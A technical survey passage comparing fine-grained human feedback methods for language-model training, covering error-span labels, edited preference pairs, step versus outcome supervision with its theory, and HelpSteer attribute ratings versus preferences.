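The second experiment collected two kinds of human label. Wu and colleagues built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ambiguous factual questions, each paired with passages from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers, then used it to answer the other 2,853 training questions. The same 15 crowd workers, selected from about 70 applicants, provided both kinds of label for the model's answers.

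Workers marked the faulty spans in an answer, identified passage sentences containing information it had left out, and rewrote it to fix all of these problems. This task and the six preference comparisons each took six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, or roughly 285 hours and $4,700 in total for each type of feedback. In both tasks, workers could see a human-written reference answer. Wu and colleagues included it to keep the comparison with supervised training fair and believe that the error labels don't require it, but the six-minute figure comes from workers who had it.

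The same annotation time produced quite different training sets:

| Reward model | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 15,438 sub-sentences | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% |

The error labels yielded about 1.8 times as many training examples as the preferences, but not 1.8 times as much information. Labels from the same answer are related, and a verdict on one clause is a smaller judgment than a comparison of two answers.

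The accuracy figures look like strong evidence that narrow questions have more reliable answers. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so the completeness model was 21 points better than chance and the preference model only 7, although the preference model had more than twice as many pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective. Agreement between workers also seems to support this. When two workers labeled the same answer, they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality and 85% of answers for completeness. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement for pairwise comparisons.

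But Wu and colleagues built the completeness model's training pairs from workers' corrected answers, not from people's comparisons. They matched each part of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, did the same for four sampled answers, and paired the samples according to how much of the corrected answer's material each one covered. The completeness model therefore had to predict the result of a fixed rule, while the preference model had to predict people's choices, which are less consistent. If the validation pairs came from the same rule, this difference explains part of the 14-point gap. About 68% of the factuality model's training sentences had no error, so its figure should be compared with the roughly 68% that a model that never reported an error would score on similar data.

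A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 policies of three sizes on QA-Feedback, using reward models stopped at different points in training. The completeness models, for example, ranged from 44% to 70% accuracy. On all three criteria, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. The researchers graded the policies with other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate, so human raters would need to confirm the result. Still, it is a reason not to treat the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% as a measure of how much better the policy will be.

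### Better on the parts, unclear on the whole

Wu and colleagues trained one policy on the three error-based rewards and one on the preference reward, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then used the reward models to score the answers to 948 test questions. The last column shows ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human-written answers.

| Policy | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | ROUGE |
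|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Error-based rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The preference reward model was right only 57% of the time, but training on it still produced nearly half of the improvement in factuality that the error-based rewards did, and about 80% of the improvement in completeness. Relevance got worse with the preference reward and only held steady with the error-based rewards. These scores favor the error-based policy because they come from the reward models used to train it, so this comparison is less fair than the one on toxicity.

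The human judgments therefore matter more here. Workers checked answers to 200 test questions and found fewer relevance and factual errors from the policy trained on error labels than from the policy trained on preferences. On completeness, the error-label policy won 19.5% of comparisons, lost 9.5% and tied the rest. If the comparisons covered all 200 questions, that is 39 wins and 19 losses. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time if the two policies were equally good.

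The workers also compared the answers as a whole. In 200 comparisons, the error-trained policy won 61 (30.5%), lost 49 (24.5%) and tied 90 (45%). Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much quite often ($p$ is about 0.25 by the usual normal approximation and 0.29 by an exact test). Reliably detecting an advantage of this size would take about 1,200 questions at the same rate of ties, more than the test set contains.

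The policy trained on error labels did at least about as well on overall judgments as the policy trained on overall preferences, and it did better on the separate criteria. This doesn't establish that people preferred the error-trained policy's answers, but it is still a respectable result for the error labels, because that policy was trained without any overall judgments.

The error labels also compared well with additional human-written answers. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another T5-large on all 3,853 human answers, and its answers were less factual and less complete than those of the error-trained policy. At 15 minutes per written answer, that dataset takes about 960 hours to produce. The data for the error-trained policy took about 535 hours, with 250 for the first 1,000 answers and 285 for the labels. The saving would shrink if annotators needed more time to label errors without a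 reference answer.

### One weight, several qualities

With separate reward models, a developer can adjust the weight of each one. Wu and colleagues tried three settings of the relevance weight, keeping the other two weights fixed, and removed each reward model in turn. In the table, the rows with weights are test set results, and the other rows are development set results.

| Training setup | Without relevance errors | Without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
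|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 ("short") | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 ("medium") | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 ("long") | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

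Increasing the weight on the relevance reward makes the policy write fewer irrelevant clauses. At a weight of 0.4, though, its answers are barely more factual and considerably less complete than the starting policy's.

One question was when the French joined the American Revolution. The short answer gives France's secret shipments in 1775, the treaty of 1778 and the later help from Spain and the Netherlands. The medium answer adds that Britain declared war on France in March 1778, and the long answer adds the names of the treaties that provoked the declaration. Nearly all of this text comes word for word from the passages. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 of the 30 examples they inspected by hand.

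Copying explains much of the trade-off. A background sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to count as factual, so it receives a reward of 0.5. If it has two clauses and the relevance model flags both, it loses twice the relevance weight. Its net reward is then $-0.3$ at a weight of 0.4, $-0.1$ at 0.3 and $+0.1$ at 0.2, so at the lowest weight, adding the sentence increases the total reward even before any gain in completeness. The factuality model's errors strengthen the incentive to copy, because they often involved sentences that rephrased a passage.

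Removing a reward model has more drastic effects. Without the relevance reward, the policy copies so much from the passages that its answers become 76% longer, and ROUGE falls from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the factuality reward, it answers directly, makes little use of the passages and invents facts. Only 64% of its sentences are free of factual errors, compared with 73.5% for the starting policy. The completeness reward matters least, since without it the answers are shorter and miss some information but are still more complete than the starting policy's.

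The conflict also appears within a single training run. Relevance rises for the first 250 steps and then declines, completeness falls and then recovers, and factuality improves throughout. A developer can still predict which direction a weight will push the answers. Training with a new setting took about 15 hours on two GPUs. *Bone Soups* (2025) reuses the three reward models and merges trained models to control such trade-offs.

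### Separating location from criterion

The two arms of the question-answering experiment differed in more than criteria and locations. The preference reward model learned from comparisons, whereas two of the three error-based models were classifiers. The values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ differed again, and only the error-based arm had reward weights to tune. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

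Two members of the original team helped isolate the effect of reward timing. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions with citations. Automatic checks scored whether an answer contained the key facts, whether its citations supported each sentence and whether each citation was necessary. One arm received these scores at the sentence or citation they referred to, and the other received their sum at the end of the answer. Both arms used the same criteria, scorers and weights.

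With PPO, placing the rewards locally improved nine of ten measures across three datasets, but only by 1.1 points on average. With rejection sampling, in which the model generates several candidates and then trains on the best one, the gain was 2.9 points. The holistic version chose among 16 complete answers, while the fine-grained version compared candidates after every sentence and continued from the best. The larger gain therefore came from a better search for good answers to imitate, whereas in PPO the local scores only affected credit assignment. On a fourth dataset, which the model hadn't trained on, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 53.6% to 56.2% with PPO and from 57.9% to 63.5% with rejection sampling.

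If much of the benefit comes from rewarding text more often, developers may be able to get it from ordinary preferences. Three methods provide more frequent rewards without needing annotators to mark errors. RED subtracts successive scores. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides a holistic reward among tokens according to how much attention the reward model paid to each, which takes almost no extra computation. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) trains a reward model to score sentences using preferences between whole responses. This model beat a response-level model by 2.7% on average on RewardBench.

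Smaller segments aren't always better. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides one preference reward first among sentences and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence, which worked better in its tests than the other levels of detail. Dividing the reward among tokens alone could help late in training but was more likely to be unstable early on. Wu and colleagues had chosen sentences and sub-sentences because their annotators often agreed that a sentence contained an error but seldom agreed on exactly where the error began and ended. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) trains on marked spans without a separate reward model for each criterion.

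It is less clear how much the criteria contribute. In *ALaRM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the data and code that Wu and colleagues released in mid-2023 to compare the three error-based reward models with a 13-billion-parameter holistic one. They generated two answers to each question and measured how often each criterion's ranking of the pair differed from the holistic model's. Rankings by factuality differed far less often than rankings by relevance, completeness or length. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues' policy could improve on separate criteria without a clear win overall, since the criteria conflict with one another and most of them are poor guides to overall preference.

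Lai and colleagues then trained T5-large on the factuality reward alone, on the holistic reward alone, and on both. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the factuality-trained policy to the holistic one in 55.9% of decided comparisons, with a spread of about 3 points across three runs. The small factuality model, trained on a few thousand labeled sentences from the same task, did at least as well as a much larger general-purpose reward model. But its policy also wrote answers a third longer, which the judge may have favored, and the holistic reward model preferred its own policy by almost the same margin. Adding the two rewards worked about as well against the holistic policy as factuality alone. Adding the factuality reward only for answers with a high holistic score produced a policy that won 59.1% against the holistic policy but only 49.2% against the factuality-trained one.

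None of these studies repeats the original comparison on a current model, with new error labels and new preferences from the same annotators. Chen and colleagues and Lai and colleagues reused the 2023 labels with T5 policies, and Huang and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic checks. Using a newer policy could matter a great deal, because T5-large made many mistakes. Annotators found 75% of its answers incomplete, and 48% of the sub-sentences in the relevance model's training set contained an error. At that rate, a yes-or-no error label carries almost one bit of information. If a stronger policy made an error in only 2% of its sub-sentences, the average label would carry about 0.14 bits, and an annotator could spend six minutes on an answer without finding anything to mark. A preference between two such answers could still be informative if one gave a better explanation.

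## Marking the faulty span or reasoning step

Wu and colleagues turned error marks into rewards. Another approach is to correct the marked text and train the policy to prefer the corrected version, which *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025) tests on long answers. In mathematics, researchers have instead asked people to label each step of a solution, and several theoretical papers now address whether such labels are necessary.

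### Turning disliked spans into preference pairs

For the span experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice with the source document in its prompt. Four annotators read both answers, highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each span and then chose the better answer (an A/B preference). The possible reasons included "lacks depth" and "feels generic or incomplete", so annotators could flag an omission by highlighting a nearby span. They marked 1,303 disliked spans in 277 answers, an average of 4.7 per answer, compared with 0.5 liked spans per answer.

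Llama then received all of one annotator's marks and revised its own answers, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. The researchers regenerated any sequence of revisions in which a step changed too much.

Suppose an annotator marks two spans in answer A on the seasons: the false sentence about distance from the Sun, and the last sentence, which ignores the southern hemisphere. Correcting the false sentence produces A1, and adding the southern hemisphere produces A2. These versions can form several kinds of preference pair. The researchers compared these kinds using Elo scores, which are higher for models that win more of their comparisons.

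| Training data | Example (worse, better) | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised training on full rewrites | A2 alone | | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B preferences | (A, B) | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | (A, A1) | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | (A, A2) | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, random subset | (A, A1) or (A1, A2) | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
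| Stepwise edits, all | (A, A1) and (A1, A2) | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than the model trained on A/B preferences, which means it would win about 73% of comparisons between them. The human scores come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, so the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The model judge's 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts gave a gap of 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291.

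Annotators took 455 seconds to complete the full task for a pair of answers, against 419 seconds for an A/B preference alone. The extra 9% of time bought an improvement from 1465 to 1634. (A footnote in the paper uses 1612 as the baseline, but that score belongs to full rewrites, which need the same marks.)

The 36-second overhead is surprisingly small. An average pair of answers received about ten marked spans with nearly four ticked reasons each, and 36 seconds is hardly enough for that many clicks. The researchers suggest that annotators already have to work out what is wrong with each long answer to choose between them, so marking spans would replace some of that reasoning. If that doesn't explain the small difference, the two timings may not be fully comparable.

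They also calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per preference pair, because one session can yield about ten pairs instead of one. But a random subset of 277 stepwise edits did nearly as well as all 1,303, so counting pairs greatly overstates the gain in efficiency.

### The labels or the cleaner pairs

Whoever chose the edits, edited pairs differ in little besides accuracy. Answers A and B also differ in coverage and length, but A and A1 differ almost entirely in one false claim. In the terms of the criterion dilution theorem, the edit keeps the other criteria nearly constant, so they can't hide the difference in accuracy.

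It also concentrates the training signal. DPO compares the log-probabilities of two texts, each a sum over tokens. With A and B, nearly every token contributes to the difference. A and A1 share their first sentence, so its terms cancel exactly, and the difference comes only from the second sentence and its effect on the probability of the third.

Very similar pairs can also make training unstable. DPO may lower the probability of the preferred text along with the rejected one, and in this experiment it sometimes failed completely on stepwise edits. The researchers therefore tried four loss functions for each kind of pair. Based on validation results, they chose DPO for A/B preferences and APO-down, a loss better suited to similar pairs, for all the edits.

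The starting models differed too. Training on edited pairs began from the model already trained on the full rewrites, whereas A/B training began from the original Llama. The extra training didn't improve the model by itself, but it could have made the later preference training more effective.

The position of the edits seems to matter. First edits and the random subset of stepwise edits each contain 277 single corrections, but the subset scored 95 points higher with human judges and 167 higher with the model judge. First edits always fix the leftmost disliked span, while the subset covers problems throughout the answer. The subset also includes later steps, where both versions already include earlier corrections.

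These results don't show that people have to choose the spans, because the experiment had no comparison with edits that Llama made without human marks or with marks in random places. The annotators agreed moderately on A/B preferences but hardly at all on exact spans. The researchers argue that annotators left out marks they would have endorsed, which is plausible because nobody asked them to find every problem. But if many different sets of marks would work, a model might be able to supply a usable set itself. The researchers also didn't check that every edit improved the answer, and they acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse because they are inconsistent.

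The experiment is good evidence that the whole procedure beats A/B preferences with about the same annotation time, but how much the human marks contributed is unknown.

### Step labels in mathematics

A step in a mathematical solution is easier to judge than a span in an essay, because it is usually either valid or not. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained with process supervision, which labels each step, to those trained with outcome supervision, which labels only the result. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that the two led to similar performance on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems from the MATH dataset, a stronger base model and far more human labels.

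"Let's Verify Step by Step" fine-tuned GPT-4 on 800,000 human step labels. The resulting reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was correct. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, well ahead of an outcome-trained model. Current models have surpassed that score. The comparison was also uneven, because the step labels covered solutions that the researchers had selected for being convincing but wrong, while the outcome model trained on a different and much larger set of random solutions.

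Their smaller experiment is more informative because it holds the solutions fixed. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large step-trained model supplied them instead. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- a label for each step up to the first error, from the large model
- one label for the whole solution, also from the large model
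- one label for the whole solution, from an automatic check of the final answer

Each reward model then picked the solution it scored highest out of 500 for each test problem. Step labels gave clearly the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model also gave noticeably better results than final-answer checks, which accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some of the gap between step labels and final-answer checks therefore comes from more accurate labels, not from knowing where the error is. Step labels still did better than the large model's whole-solution labels, which Lightman and colleagues consider the more relevant baseline.

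Labeling steps only up to the first error made the comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels fairer. For a correct solution, both carry the same information, namely that every step is right. For a wrong solution with ten steps, the position of the first error adds at most 3.3 bits to the verdict, which itself carries at most one bit. Recording that position may also take almost no extra work, because without an answer key, a person can establish that a solution is wrong only by finding a mistake.

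When problems have an answer key, a computer can check final answers with almost no human effort, while step labels still take people's time. Choosing which solutions to label can make those labels more useful. Lightman and colleagues estimate that step labels were 2.6 times as data-efficient when people labeled mostly convincing wrong solutions rather than randomly chosen solutions.

In the small experiment, step labels transfer more of what a much larger model has learned, an advantage that human labels might not match. The reward models also only selected solutions from a fixed policy, so the results don't show how much training with those reward models would improve a policy.

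### Training on the final answer

Developers have since found ways to train models without human step labels on problems with checkable answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, point to two. The first trains the policy directly on whether its final answer is right, as DeepSeek did with R1. The second infers step labels by having a model complete the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

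Using these success rates as step rewards can favor the wrong step. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time after step X, whatever it does next. After step Y it succeeds only 30% of the time, but one continuation always works. The best policy takes Y and then that continuation. Yet if each step's reward is the success rate after it, the X route earns $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ and the best Y route only $0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3$.

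Rewarding the change in the success rate avoids this problem. If the rate starts at 50%, the X route earns $0.3 + 0 = 0.3$ and the Y route earns $-0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5$. The intermediate values cancel, as they did when Wu and colleagues rewarded changes in toxicity. Jia and colleagues prove in general that rewarding this change, known as the advantage, gives the right optimal policy whichever model completes the solutions, while rewarding the success rate itself can give the wrong one.

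### When a total reward is enough

Jia and colleagues also ask whether step labels have any basic statistical advantage. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ solutions, each with $H$ steps and a known total reward but no step rewards. Their method finds a step-reward function whose values add up to the observed totals, then gives the inferred rewards to an algorithm that expects step labels. If the true reward function is among the candidates $\mathcal{R}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most on the order of

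$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The important term is $C_{\text{sa}}$, which measures coverage. It compares how often $\pi$ takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ with how often the policy that produced the data did so, and takes the largest ratio:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

Suppose every solution has ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. The data policy chooses at random, while $\pi$ always takes the better option. At each step, $\pi$ takes that option twice as often as the data policy, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But $\pi$ produces the complete sequence of ten better choices 1,024 times as often as the data policy. Earlier analyses of outcome labels often depended on this full-sequence ratio, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

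A model's inferred step rewards might be too high for step three and too low for step seven by the same amount, and still add up to the correct total. If many solutions pass through the same state between those steps, however, the data will combine the same beginnings with different endings. The errors then can't cancel in every combination, so the inferred rewards will add up to the wrong total for some solutions, which reveals the errors.

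Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Those factors can matter a great deal to someone paying for labels, because $n$ must grow with $H^3$ to keep the error bound constant, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. The bound covers the worst case, and learning from outcome labels may take far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't show that an outcome label is as informative as a set of step labels.

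It also guarantees little for language models. When a model writes text token by token, the state is everything it has written so far, so solutions that diverge never return to the same state, and the last state contains the whole solution. In the ten-step example, $C_{\text{sa}}$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their analysis of DPO. The better bound would apply only if different texts could count as the same state, for example if all partial solutions that had correctly established $x = 5$ were equivalent for the remaining steps.

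The theorem also extends to preferences between whole solutions under the Bradley-Terry model. The error bound then gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards, because a comparison carries little information when one solution's total reward is much higher than the other's.

### Where outcome labels fall behind

Three later results show when step labels have a larger advantage. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses what to try next instead of using a fixed dataset. They find a similar near-equivalence when coverage is good, for both total rewards and preferences. But they also construct a class of two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows only quadratically in the number of reward parameters $d$ if the learner sees step rewards, and exponentially in $d$ if it sees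 only totals.

A total reward can hide useful information. For example, suppose the first step earns $x$ and the second earns $\max(0, -x)$. The total is $\max(0, x)$, which is zero for every negative $x$. In that range, a learner that sees only the total can't tell whether $x$ is getting closer to positive values, although either step reward would show this. The example is compatible with the coverage theorem because the learner with step rewards succeeds by exploiting the simple form of the rewards, not by relying on good coverage.

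Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model to the totals first and then using it to guide exploration. In the worst case, the learner gets stuck because new data never corrects the model's mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future values together. Standard RLHF fits its reward model first, but it usually starts from a capable policy and doesn't need to explore from scratch.

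Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that the evidence about an early step fades as later steps follow it. In this model, each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If that difference is initially $\Delta^2$, then a test that uses only final outcomes to distinguish a good step $t$ from a bad one, with total error $\epsilon$, needs at least

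$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes. With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the test can reach back about 110 steps if $\eta = 0.9$, but only 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Sampling more completions from the same point helps less than it might seem, because their results are correlated. On grade-school math problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, so even a very large number of completions was worth only about two independent ones.

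Labeling only some of the steps can be enough to fix this problem. Each checked step provides nearer evidence about the steps before it, and when $\eta$ is constant, evenly spaced checks work best for the step that is hardest to judge. By the formula, a 100-step solution with a reach of 32 steps needs at least three intermediate checks. This suggests a cheaper annotation scheme than the one Lightman and colleagues used, although Emadi tested the spacing only on simulated processes.

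Adding up step rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. A policy that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps, but produces a fully correct solution only 37% of the time if errors are independent. Multiplying the step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues do, accounts for this.

Emadi places this setting outside the coverage theorem because coverage there worsens exponentially with the number of steps. But the lower bound applies only to tests that use final outcomes alone, and a reward model can also use the steps. Such a model could learn which late states usually lead to success, then which earlier states lead to those. Moreover, if later steps erase nearly all evidence of an early mistake, that mistake has little effect on whether the final answer is right. Missing it therefore matters mainly to a developer who wants the reasoning itself to be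 correct.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) gives a smaller estimate of the advantage. It compares how many examples outcome and process supervision need to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution reaches the right answer. The claimed ratio of outcome to process examples grows as $n/\ln n$, where $n$ is here the number of steps. This holds when different models can produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps, which is probably true of most language models. Since $n/\ln n$ is less than $n$, the ratio is within Jia and colleagues' polynomial factors.

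Guo's derivation is less convincing than the measurement. The upper bound on error with step labels and the lower bound on error with outcome labels both scale roughly as $n \ln T / T$ as the number of examples $T$ grows, so dividing one by the other doesn't produce the claimed ratio. On MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, Guo found that outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples to reach the same verifier error, while the formula predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after correcting for noisy labels.

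Process supervision has a clear advantage per solution, but if annotators label every step (14.3 on average), it uses about three times as many individual labels to reach the same error. It saves human time only if judging a whole solution takes more than about a fifth as long as labeling its steps. That condition is easy to meet when a person must read the solution either way, but impossible when a computer checks the answer.

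### Dense rewards without dense labels

Many tasks have neither an answer key nor step labels, only preferences between complete responses. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* infers sentence rewards from these preferences, much as Jia and colleagues infer step rewards from totals. As in the toxicity experiment, a sentence's reward is the change in score that it causes. Here a weighted sum of the changes gives the response's total, which trains on preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

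$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[r(x, c_1,\dots,c_i) - r(x, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})\big]$$

Here $c_i$ is sentence $i$. The weights $w_i$ are needed because, if they were all equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary response-level model. The model learns to set the weights by comparing its internal representation of the text so far with that of the full response.

The researchers trained response-level, sentence-level and token-level reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same preferences. The sentence-level model's lead over the response-level model on RewardBench came mostly from reasoning tasks, where its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 81.8%. On safety and difficult chat prompts, it led by less than one point. The token-level model had the lowest average of the three.

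They then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with different rewards. A judge compared the policies' answers on 805 prompts, and the last column shows the results adjusted for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

| Reward for the opposing policy | Win rate of the sentence-level policy | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level model, one reward at the end | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Sentence-level model, one combined reward at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |
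| Response-level model, split among sentences | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Token-level model | 53.4% | 62.8% |

The two policies in the second row used the same reward model and differed only in the timing of the reward. Giving the rewards sentence by sentence also raised the reward model's score faster during training. But with 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is roughly 1.8 points, so the adjusted advantage of 3.4 points is small and uncertain. The adjusted advantage over the ordinary response-level reward is even smaller.

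The third row shows a risk in making holistic rewards denser after the reward model is trained. The researchers split the response-level reward by subtracting successive scores, as RED does, and got a much worse policy. They attribute this to inaccurate scores for unfinished text, since the reward model had learned only from complete responses. Training the reward model to build its total from sentence scores reduced the problem, but a model that predicts which response people prefer may still not identify the sentence they would mark as wrong.

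## Attribute ratings against preferences in the HelpSteer datasets

Attribute ratings score each criterion separately but don't show which parts of a response the scores refer to. The best data for comparing these ratings with preferences comes from the HelpSteer datasets, because one of them has both kinds of label for the same pairs of responses. A group at NVIDIA began publishing the series in 2023 and has also used the ratings to train policies to write responses with the attribute values a user requests.

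### Two sets of labels on the same responses

For the first dataset, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with one annotator per response. They argued that ratings scale better than comparisons, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses to a prompt.

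Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected fewer responses for *HelpSteer2* than for HelpSteer but put more effort into each. They gathered two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, mostly from real ChatGPT conversations, and had at least three annotators rate each response. They kept the three annotations that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even these differed by more than two points in helpfulness, discarding about half of the annotations overall. The extra effort seems to have improved the data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on HelpSteer, though some of that gain may come from the newer dataset's more realistic prompts and stronger responses.

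The table measures agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements most. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
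| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Clearer guidelines and filtering both helped raise agreement, though filtering would have raised it even if the annotators' judgment had stayed the same. Agreement on coherence may be low because nearly all the responses were coherent (the average rating was 3.64 out of 4), which left little real variation for annotators to agree on.

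Correctness ratings nearly duplicate helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.94. Given this correlation and the spread of the ratings, the two ratings of a response typically differ by less than half a point. When three annotators agree at about 0.79, the average of their ratings has a reliability of roughly 0.92, so two such averages with independent errors could correlate at no more than about 0.92. The higher observed correlation implies that the errors are shared, as the halo effect would predict.

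After rating both responses, annotators chose the better one, marked their preference as one of three strengths and wrote a short reason. Wang and colleagues released these labels later in 2024 as HelpSteer2-Preference. They again kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which these judgments still differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to a tie. This filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 and left 6,766 pairs for training.

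### The matched comparison of 2024

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known. The last column shows accuracy on the benchmark's hard chat category, which pairs a good response with an excellent one.

| Training labels | Overall | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
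| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings alone | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Preferences, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Preferences, strength as a margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Preferences, strength as a weight | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength as a weight | 93.7% | 85.7% |

Each overall score has a sampling error of about half a point, so helpfulness ratings and strength-weighted preferences are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses everything the annotators recorded. Plain Bradley-Terry training does not use the recorded preference strengths.

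The extra attributes didn't help either, even though the five-attribute model had an advantage. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench itself to find the best weights for combining the model's five outputs. They also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of every model. The correlations suggest that the extra attributes added little because correctness mostly repeats the helpfulness rating, while complexity and verbosity have little to do with which response is better.

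The comparison used the same prompts and responses for both kinds of model but different amounts of training. The rating models were trained for two passes over about 20,000 responses, and the preference models for one pass over 6,766 pairs. Training took 24 node-hours for ratings and 8 for preferences, so the preference models reached about the same accuracy with a third of the computation. Annotators gave both kinds of label in one session, and Wang and colleagues don't report separate times, so the experiment can't show which format takes less time to collect.

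These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Further adjusting the best model raised its RewardBench score to 94.1%, the highest on that benchmark in October 2024. A year later, the same model scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark. It scored 43.1% on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

### Why preference strength mattered

Using strength as a weight worked better than using it as a margin, and the difference lies in how hard each loss pushes the two scores apart. If the preferred response leads by $\Delta$ and the strength is $m$, the push is

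$$\text{plain: } \sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \text{margin: } \sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \text{weight: } m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the better response 3 points below the other. If annotators called it "slightly better" ($m=1$), the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.98 under the margin loss and 0.95 under the weighted loss. If they called it "much better" ($m=3$), the magnitudes are 1.00 and 2.86. The margin mainly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When a "much better" response scores 1 point higher than the other, the margin loss gradient still has magnitude 0.88, nearly as large as when that response scores 3 points lower.

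Wang and colleagues also suggest that weighting reduces noise, because annotators make more mistakes when the difference is slight.

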